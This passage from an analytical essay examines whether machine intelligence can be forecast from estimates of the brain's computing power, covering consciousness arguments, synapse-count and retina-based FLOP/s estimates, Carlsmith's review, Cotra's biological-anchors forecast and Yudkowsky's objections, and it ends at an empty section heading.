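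That leaves the exception in the conclusion, that computers might borrow their sense of what matters. People with bodies have written an enormous amount about babies, hunger and cold weather, and a system that learns from it can produce a sensible packing list. Its common sense may be second-hand, but that affects a forecast of performance only if the results are worse, for instance in situations that nobody has written about. If the machine's goals are borrowed too, it may not pursue what we care about, however capable it is, because it doesn't share our needs. That is a reason to worry about what a superintelligent machine would do, but it doesn't suggest that building one is impossible.

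The case for separating intelligence from consciousness rests on a dilemma. If consciousness makes no difference to what a creature can do, a machine without it is at no disadvantage. If it does make a difference, it must do so through some effect, such as combining information from different senses or weighing imagined futures, and a machine could match the creature by producing the same effect in another way. Seth mentions regret as an example of how intelligence and consciousness may be connected, since a creature that feels regret, and not just disappointment, probably has to be able to predict the results of its actions and choose between plans. However, a chess program does something similar on every move, presumably without feeling regret.

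The second half of the dilemma has a gap because nobody can rule out an effect that only consciousness can produce. But a defender of this idea should be able to name a task that requires consciousness and explain why no unconscious process could do it. Computers can now do many of the tasks people have proposed, such as playing good chess and holding a conversation, apparently without being conscious.

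### What follows for premise 1

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) divides biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could in principle copy all of the brain's information processing but would still not be conscious, because it is made of the wrong material. According to Type B, living things can process information in ways that machines can't, and consciousness depends on this.

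They argue that no experiment could support Type A. Suppose surgeons replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that does exactly the same processing. The patient says she is still conscious and behaves as she always did. A Type A theorist must say that her consciousness may be gone anyway, and nothing she says or does could settle the question. Whether or not this is a good criticism of Type A, it means that Type A doesn't threaten premise 1, because a difference that never shows up in behaviour can't stop a machine from solving problems.

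Type B could threaten premise 1. For consciousness, Klatzmann and Doerig require its defenders to show both that a feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. They think nobody has yet shown both about the same feature. To refute premise 1, a critic would have to show that *intelligence* depends on a feature unique to living things. Showing that the brain uses such a feature wouldn't be enough because, as Klatzmann and Doerig point out, people rely on biology to add whole numbers, but calculators can add them without it.

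Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on which view is right and, in some cases, on how one reads the premise. If Searle is right, no computer will be intelligent in his literal sense just by running a program, but he allows that a computer might do everything an intelligent person does. Seth's main view is compatible with the premise, but his more provocative suggestion would make it false for some abilities, which he doesn't specify.

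If Milinkovic and Aru are right, a conventional computer can't carry out the brain's own processing, so the premise is false when taken strictly. A computer might still reach the same abilities by other means, but the brain would then be much weaker evidence that it will, because the computer wouldn't share the organisation that makes the brain intelligent.

If the argument from bodily needs is right, it is the most damaging to the premise. Engineers would then have to build a machine with something of its own at stake, perhaps one that had to find energy and repair its own parts. That would be closer to creating artificial life than to writing a better program, and faster processors would be a poor basis for predicting when anyone will do it.

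## How the brain's computing power is estimated

Premise 2 is that the brain's capacity can be measured and compared with a computer's. Engineers measure a computer by timing it on a standard set of calculations. A person who took the same test would manage far less than one operation per second, but that score wouldn't measure what the brain can do. So forecasters estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work. Some start with a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, and scale up its operations per second to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between neurons and assign each signal a number of operations. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second, mostly because they disagree about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy.

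### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and because robot builders had already written programs that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, calculated as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
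2. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
6. Matching the brain therefore takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The fifth step is the least reliable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimate for the brain had grown. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got about 10¹². In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Both retina-based estimates used the same figure for the retina,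 10⁹.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, considered scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. Depending on the measure, the brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, so Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina could lead to anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Volume isn't obviously a better measure than neuron count, since a large neuron might do more work than a small one or might just have longer fibres.

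Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that something expected hasn't appeared, and adapt to different levels of light. Deep neural networks (those with many layers) that predict the retina's output on natural images seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

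Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second assumes efficient programs that would each do the job of a group of neurons, though for most of the brain nobody knew how to write them. He knew the figure was too low for copying neurons one by one. Divided among the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, it comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each, and a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. In an essay for Edge, he wrote that copying every neuron would need more computing power, "maybe a lot", but would make the programming easier, because with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, nobody would have to discover an efficient method for each group.

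### Counting synapses

The more common method multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

| Inputs | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

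The low and high inputs are Carlsmith's. Neither is an extreme, yet the high answer is ten thousand times the low one.

The number of synapses in the brain is uncertain because researchers can see them only with an electron microscope, and synapses start to decay soon after death. Most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron.

Kurzweil and Bostrom almost certainly set the rate of signals too high. Individual neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but firing uses energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. An average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. He estimated that the actual average in the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second.

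The number of operations per signal depends on how closely the computer has to simulate the synapse. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which takes one addition. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this. Allowing 100 operations leaves some room for complications that the simplest model omits.

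The formula also assumes that the computer does nothing at a synapse until a signal arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at each step of simulated time. With a thousand steps per second and one operation per step, 10¹⁴ synapses need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, compared with 10¹³ in the first row of the table. This programming choice can change the answer as much as all three inputs together.

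Published estimates of this type mostly fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, but this agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Kurzweil used a signal rate at least 200 times as high as Carlsmith's, but his result fell within the same range because he allowed only one operation per signal. The estimates also use roughly the same formula, so they will all be wrong if it leaves out something important.

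### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough review of these estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It draws on conversations with more than thirty experts and compares four methods of estimation.

The *mechanistic method* estimates how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith gives it the most weight. It includes the synapse count and adds the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a computer may have to recalculate each neuron's state thousands of times per second, so the addition isn't negligible. A very simple firing rule takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley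 equations for a neuron's voltage take about a million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks these equations are more detailed than necessary.

He decides what to leave out by looking at the signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest. This partly answers Chirimuuta's objection that scientists merely assume which parts of the brain process information, because it gives a reason for leaving something out. The rule is harder to apply, because nobody can record everything that arrives at a neuron's synapses in a living brain, and so nobody can check whether a simple model always produces the right signals.

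The brain also has signals that don't depend on ordinary synapses, such as neuropeptides. Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, respond to nearby activity and can influence it. Carlsmith accepts that some of these signals matter but doubts that they add much to the total. Neuropeptides are slow, and at one type of nerve ending it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. A non-neuronal cell uses roughly 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be strange if glia did most of the brain's computing. The amount of computation that learning requires is less certain, but several models of it also fit within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

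People have also applied Moravec's *functional method* to vision. A neural network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed. The primary visual cortex contains perhaps 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything that this region does, the whole brain would need only about 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. But the region also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and the network makes mistakes that people don't, so the true figure is higher by an unknown factor.

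The *limit method* uses the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit that the brain erases, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. The weak point is probably the assumption that one FLOP per erased bit is enough, since imitating a physical process might take many operations even when the process itself erases few bits.

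The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the rate at which signals cross connections in the brain, then looked at how many FLOP/s computers with a given communication rate usually have. This gave about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method assumes that the ratio of communication to computation is the same in brains and computers, which there is little reason to expect. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and did not check the numbers.

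Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. Both are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Some of the experts started with simple models and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started with the brain's full complexity and wanted evidence that any simplification was safe. Because little evidence is available, the side with the burden of proof usually loses the argument.

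Carlsmith attaches two conditions to his estimate that people often leave out when they quote him. The computer must have the right software, including whatever it has to learn, and he says this may be very hard to create. It must also have enough memory, and move data fast enough, to keep its processors busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, storing the synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every step. A computer with far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can still be unable to do what a brain does if it fails either condition.

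### The case for much higher figures

Modelling the brain in more detail gives a higher estimate of its computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives rough estimates for many of the levels of detail it lists. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A network of spiking neurons needs 10¹⁸, a model that also tracks the products of metabolism needs 10²⁵, and one that follows single molecules needs 10⁴³. Most people at their workshop favoured the range from spiking neurons to metabolism, which spans a ten-million-fold difference in computing power.

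In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's estimate was badly out of date because it treated neurons as simple switches. By then, neuroscientists had recorded *dendritic spikes*, electrical pulses that start in a neuron's branches and can strengthen nearby signals before they reach the cell body. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron works much like a small convolutional network, the kind engineers use to recognise images, and from this he estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound because it left out glia and most of what proteins and genes do inside the cell.

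However, his figure depends heavily on a few choices. To model how charge spreads through a neuron, he used convolution, which requires a lot of computation. He acknowledged that a technique requiring much less computation reproduces the activity of real neurons well enough, but he rejected it because a model built that way generally can't learn. He also assigned almost all the brain's computation to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. This is hard to reconcile with the case of a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, which doctors in China described in 2014. Her speech was slurred and she walked unsteadily, but she was married and had a daughter. His synapse counts are also inconsistent. He gave the brain about 10 trillion synapses in total, but by his own figures the cerebrum alone must have over 100 trillion.

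David Beniaguev and colleagues provided better evidence in a study first released in 2019 and published in 2021. They fed random signals through the synapses of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers to match the model well. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, one hidden layer was enough. The complexity therefore seems to come mainly from those receptors, whose channels respond to voltage and stay open for a relatively long time.

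Carlsmith used the seven-layer network to estimate the computing power of the whole brain. The network does about ten million multiplications, and as many additions, for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Modelling real neurons might take still more, since the network copied a simulated neuron and nobody knows how closely the simulation matches a real one.

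But the network may be larger than necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a much smaller one might work, and released their data so that others could look for it. They required very precise predictions, which the brain may not need. They also suggested a good test, which is to train a real neuron to do something that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron could learn that, it would be strong evidence against the low estimates. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it could.

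### Copying a mechanism or doing its job

The main reply to the high estimates is that simulating a mechanism usually takes more computing power than performing its function. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, a neuron's behavior might be very hard to predict even if its function is simple.

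The network in Beniaguev and colleagues' study ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed neuron model it imitated. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that simulating the whole brain with the detailed model would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The study shows that a substitute can need much less computation than the original, though people also cite it as evidence that imitating neurons takes a lot of computation.

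Counting a processor's components can greatly overstate the computation needed to do its job. The 6502, a 1970s processor used in many early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors and commonly ran at a million clock ticks per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick, much as forecasters count synapses, gives an estimate of 3.5 billion operations per second. But the chip carries out roughly 400,000 instructions per second. Even if a modern computer needs ten operations to imitate each instruction, it can do the chip's job with about a thousandth of the estimated computation.

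Simulating a neuron may take far more computation than the calculation the neuron performs. One neuron helps a locust jump away from an approaching object, and researchers think that the electrical processes inside it compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do this calculation in a few steps, but simulating the cell with even the simplest Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond.

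To save this computation, though, a programmer has to know what the system does. Someone imitating a 6502 can look up its instructions in a manual. In 2017 Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording studied a simulated 6502 as if they had no manual, using the standard methods of neuroscience. They could record and alter anything in the simulation, but they still couldn't work out in any meaningful way how the chip processed information. Neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for. Anyone who wants to build a machine by copying a brain may therefore have to simulate the brain's mechanism, at least at first. The low figures are more relevant to someone who expects to reproduce the brain's abilities another way.

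Dettmers thought it arrogant to expect algorithms better than the brain's. He argued that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution must have optimised them ruthlessly, and that we don't know how they learn. This is a good reason to think the brain wastes little energy, but a weaker reason to think a computer needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, because a process that takes a cell little energy can take a computer a lot of computing. Diffusion, for example, takes a neuron almost no energy, but a computer has to calculate it step by step. Evolution also had to build on existing brains rather than start again with a better design. Dettmers himself saw some truth in the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying the complicated movements of a bird's wings. He questioned which details of the brain a computer could leave out, and this is still the main difference between the low estimates and the high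 ones.

### Which physical differences matter

Critics of the brain-computer analogy often point to physical differences between brains and computers. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo quantifies several of them in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018). Some of these differences change the estimate of the brain's computing power a good deal, and others hardly affect it.

A personal computer can do about 10 billion basic operations per second, while a neuron can do at most about a thousand. This difference has little effect on the estimate of the brain's total computing power, because the estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals arrive, which already accounts for the slowness of neurons. Faster parts may have other advantages, but they don't change how many operations the brain's work requires.

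Parallelism doesn't change the total number of operations either. A neuron exchanges signals with about a thousand others, and billions of neurons work at once. Luo illustrates this with a tennis player who returns a serve within a few hundred milliseconds, too little time for a long chain of neurons to fire one after another. A fast enough computer can imitate many slow parts by simulating them in turn. But at 10 billion operations per second, one processor would need 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, to do 10¹⁵ operations. In practice the computer must therefore also be parallel, with processors that exchange results quickly enough.

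Noise probably lowers the estimate. Luo puts the precision of most quantities in the nervous system at about 1 part in 100 at best, so a computer doesn't need its ordinary 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for each operation. The brain can get a more precise result by averaging. If 100 neurons carry the same noisy signal, their average is about ten times as precise as any one of them, or 1 part in 1,000. A computer can store a number to that precision in ten bits, so one number might replace all 100 neurons. Good had this saving in mind when he suggested that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. The size of the saving depends on how many neurons carry the same signal, which nobody knows for most of the brain.

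The brain's use of continuous quantities could raise the estimate. A circuit can add two electrical currents by joining two wires, while a digital computer needs many transistors to add two numbers. Fine timing could also raise the estimate. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. A simulation with ten-microsecond steps would need 100,000 steps per second, a hundred times as many as one with millisecond steps. If only a few circuits need such precision, the total will hardly change, but if many do, the usual figures are much too low.

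Energy affects the cost of running a machine but doesn't determine how many operations the machine needs. The brain's energy supply is still useful evidence about its computing power. Lennie used it to show that neurons must fire less often than Kurzweil and Bostrom assumed, and the limit method uses it to set an upper bound.

The most practical difference between a brain and a conventional computer may be where memory is kept, because the computer has to fetch most of its data from separate chips. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would supply Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But even the larger version has only 32 gigabytes, so it would take about 3,000 of them to hold the synapses in their own memory. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone could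 therefore underestimate the size of the machine by a factor of hundreds. If each synapse received one signal per second, the machine would also have to fetch about 100 terabytes every second.

### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith compares his estimates to working out how many bricks you need to bridge a river when the only bridge you can study is an old steel one. You might calculate how many bricks it would take to do what the steel does, and conclude that 100,000 are enough. The minimum could be much lower, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

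Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated animals and people by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". His calculation can't establish that minimum, because it relies on the 100 instructions that existing vision programs used for each detection, and a better program might use 50. According to Moravec, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that even the computers of the day, which ran at about a million operations per second, were powerful enough for human-level intelligence, and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Few people would agree with McCarthy now, but counting synapses can't prove him wrong, because his claim was about what an ideal program would need.

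The brain might still be a good guide to the minimum computing power that some tasks require. Christiano expected that at least a few tasks use most of the brain's resources and that its methods for them are close to the most efficient possible. For those tasks, an estimate of the computing the brain does would be close to what any machine needs. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, and it would be very hard to prove. A working program can show that a certain amount of computing power is enough, but proving that a task requires that much would mean ruling out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of.

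The idea of computing power "equivalent" to a brain is confused, because "equivalent" can mean several things. Similarly, the number of bricks needed to replace a steel bridge depends on whether the new bridge must carry the same traffic, have the same shape or be something that local builders could put up. A machine might have to do everything a brain does by any method, by a method like the brain's, or by a method that engineers could realistically find. Each requirement gives a different number of FLOP/s, and the second also requires deciding how similar to the brain's the method must be.

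No single number of FLOP/s equals a brain, so a machine of "equal capacity" in premise 3 can only sensibly mean one with enough computing power to do what a brain does, given the right program.

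## Whether a machine with the brain's computing power would match its intelligence

Premise 3 is that a machine with the brain's computing power will reach human-level intelligence. By Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, machines may have had enough computing power since 2008, when Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, became the first to sustain that speed. A single H100 AI chip does about as many operations per second at reduced precision. But Roadrunner mostly simulated nuclear weapons, and it was no more intelligent than the slower machines it replaced.

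So the premise could be true only in its careful version, which also requires the machine to be suitably organised and taught. Defenders of that version have to explain why people would meet this requirement soon after they had the hardware.

### The software objection

The software objection is that a forecast based on hardware leaves out the harder part of matching the brain's intelligence, which is working out what program to run. A computer does what its program specifies, within the limits set by its speed. A faster computer recalculates a spreadsheet sooner, but the extra speed won't make the spreadsheet prove a theorem.

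In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) illustrates this with an imaginary scientist in 1858 who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, and concludes that a ship will do the same once it is as big as the moon. The longest ship of his day is about 200 metres long, and the record doubles roughly every eighteen years. He thinks the moon is 350 kilometres across, a tenth of its true width, so he needs about eleven doublings and predicts spaceships in 2052. He has measured the trend in ship sizes well enough, but he doesn't know that ships need rockets to reach space.

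The comparison is a little unfair because a ship's length has almost nothing to do with leaving the atmosphere. Many programs do work better on faster computers, and some useful ones can't run on slow computers at all. Moravec relied on this in 1998 when he argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second, because researchers mostly used advances in hardware to get cheaper computers rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

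The best evidence for Moravec's view came later. Researchers had a good method for training neural networks with several layers by 1986, but it didn't become dominant until 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet's builders had added some new ideas, but they also had two fast graphics cards and over a million labelled photographs. For much of the time in between, researchers had the main idea but lacked the computing power and data to make it work well.

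However, this shows only that a shortage of computing power can hold AI back. It doesn't show that the shortage ends when computers match the brain's computing power, or that the ideas needed for human-level intelligence already exist.

### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain's capacity at ten trillion operations per second. He wrote that if the trend in computing continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. People often say that he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with Moravec making that prediction. Several readers objected and quoted *Mind Children*, which is more cautious.

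These dates are for hardware. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went back to the book and found that Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038. The computer scientist Paul Christiano read him as expecting AI to have a transformative effect between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that even in 1998, when Moravec expected cheap machines with the brain's capacity in the 2020s, he treated the hardware as a prerequisite and didn't commit to how long researchers would need to make use of it. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have changed his prediction by 1998, having had ten years to watch the earlier one become less likely.

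Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast held up very well. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year the predicted supercomputer arrived. The cheap version came well ahead of schedule. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card, used mostly for games, that could do about eleven trillion operations per second. If Moravec's estimate for the brain was right, ordinary people could then buy as much computing power as a brain has.

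Kurzweil's dates for brain-level hardware were too early. In 1992 he expected a personal computer to match the brain's computing power in 2012. By 2001, according to Yudkowsky's summary, he put the requirement at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. The fastest gaming card on sale that year cost $1,599 and did about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision, about 240 times fewer. But Kurzweil allowed extra time for software. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would be able to pass for a human in conversation by 2029, ten years after the date he then gave for the hardware.

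This record is evidence against the view that human-level intelligence will appear as soon as the hardware does. It can't refute the careful version of premise 3, because defenders of that version can always reply that nobody had taught the machines properly. But if they do, the premise can't be used to predict a date until someone estimates how long the teaching will take.

### Training instead of programming

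Machine learning suggests a way to estimate that cost. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes two ways to get a computer to do a task. A programmer can write exact instructions, which the computer then follows quickly and cheaply, or engineers can train a neural network on a very large number of examples. Nobody knows how to write exact instructions for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, but a network can learn to do it from a million labelled pictures. Karnofsky calls training a "brute-force, expensive alternative" to programming.

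This is a much better answer to the software objection than Moravec had. If training works for the abilities that make up general intelligence, nobody has to discover the program for each one, because engineers can in effect use computation to produce it.

However, training a network takes far more computation than running it. Alexander notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, runs on a medium-sized computer, but that training it on that computer would have taken tens or hundreds of years. The early forecasters compared the brain with the machine that would run the finished program. On this view, they should also have asked how much computation producing the program would take.

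Karnofsky warns that training also requires a huge number of tries at the task, which may be prohibitively difficult for engineers to provide. Every page on the internet supplies hundreds of tries at predicting the next word of a text, but each try at running a company for ten years takes ten years, unless the system can learn the job from shorter tries.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the most detailed attempt to turn this reasoning into a date. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's report. She asked when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her method works like this:

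1. Estimate how much computation the finished system will need to run. Cotra took about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, to allow for human designs being less efficient than natural ones.
2. Estimate the number of parameters. She expected the system to do somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
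3. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
4. Reduce that figure each year as algorithms improve.
5. Work out what the computation will cost each year as computers get cheaper.
6. Find the year in which somebody will be willing to pay.

The third step is the most uncertain. Cotra multiplied three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

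She got the number of examples from a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing networks, under which larger networks need more examples. She called the length of an example the *horizon*, which is roughly how long the system has to act before anyone can judge how well it did. The horizon might be a second for predicting a word and years for learning a profession. But a system that has learned to write good sentences may be able to write a good essay without practising on whole essays.

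Suppose the system uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and each example lasts 32 seconds. With about 3 × 10¹³ examples, training takes roughly 10³¹ FLOP. If each example lasts nine hours instead, the total is about a thousand times higher. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she used three ranges, and added three other *biological anchors*, quantities from biology that might indicate how much training compute is needed. Her median estimates, with the weights that Alexander reports, were:

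| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples last from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples last from several hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
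| Lifetime | Training resembles what a brain does between birth and the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Evolution | Training resembles what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra put that anchor at 10⁴¹ FLOP. She assumed that neurons first appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago and that, for most of the time since, a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10²¹ of these ancestors alive at any moment, each doing 10⁴ FLOP/s, evolution would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ in total. Later accounts vary. Alexander gave 10⁴¹ in 2022 but 10⁴⁵ in 2026, and a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue gets 10⁴³ from a similar calculation.

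To turn these numbers into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that, up to a limit of 1% of national GDP.

The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. If the computation needed and the price of computation both halve every two and a half years, each will have halved ten times by 2045, reducing the cost about a millionfold to $300 billion. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP in 2045 will be about $440 billion. On these assumptions, somebody could afford the system in the mid-2040s.

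Combining all the anchors, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly later dates, with a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says the framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. Cotra's forecast could therefore be too early if data or ideas prove scarcer than computation, and too late if someone finds a method that needs much less computation.

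### Yudkowsky's comparison with watts

Yudkowsky thought it was unsound to predict machine intelligence by comparing a computer's computing power with the brain's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he observed, but nobody would conclude that a machine with general intelligence will also need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived when engineers learned to supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how each of them uses it.

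Yudkowsky divided the timing of human-level AI into three unknowns: how much computing power people will have, how much they will know about building minds, and how much computing power they will need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph. He thought Moravec had estimated the retina's computing power carefully because it was possible to estimate, although it wasn't the number Moravec needed.

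He also thought estimates based on biology were probably too high. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so the computation needed for a given result should keep falling. Chips are also much faster than neurons, so they can work through long chains of steps, some of which can't be split among slower parts, no matter how many there are. He argued that a good enough designer could therefore build a mind that needs fewer operations per second than the brain.

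The comparison with watts is a strong objection to treating the brain's FLOP/s as a threshold. Using Cotra's estimates, Karnofsky judged GPT-3 to be slightly smaller than a mouse's brain. GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph about the French Revolution, but it couldn't find its way around a barn, as a mouse can. The two had similar computing power but almost no abilities in common, as Yudkowsky would expect.

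But the objection goes too far if it means that the brain's computation is no more informative than its energy use. Giving a neural network more computation, through more parameters and more training, usually makes it better at its task, whereas giving a chip more electricity doesn't improve the program it runs. Computation is therefore closer than energy to what produces intelligence, and it is reasonable to ask how much the one known example, the brain, uses. The answer can't be very precise, because nobody knows how many of a network's operations are equivalent to one of the brain's.

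Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's median forecast, thirty-two years away, nearly matched Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years in the future. He suggested that her model had enough adjustable numbers to produce whatever date seemed reasonable. The researcher Matthew Barnett checked the law against a collection of past forecasts. After he dropped those later than 2100, the typical forecast was about twenty-five years ahead. This is some evidence that forecasters favour dates that feel comfortably far away, but it doesn't show which of Cotra's numbers was wrong.

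### Shulman's reply

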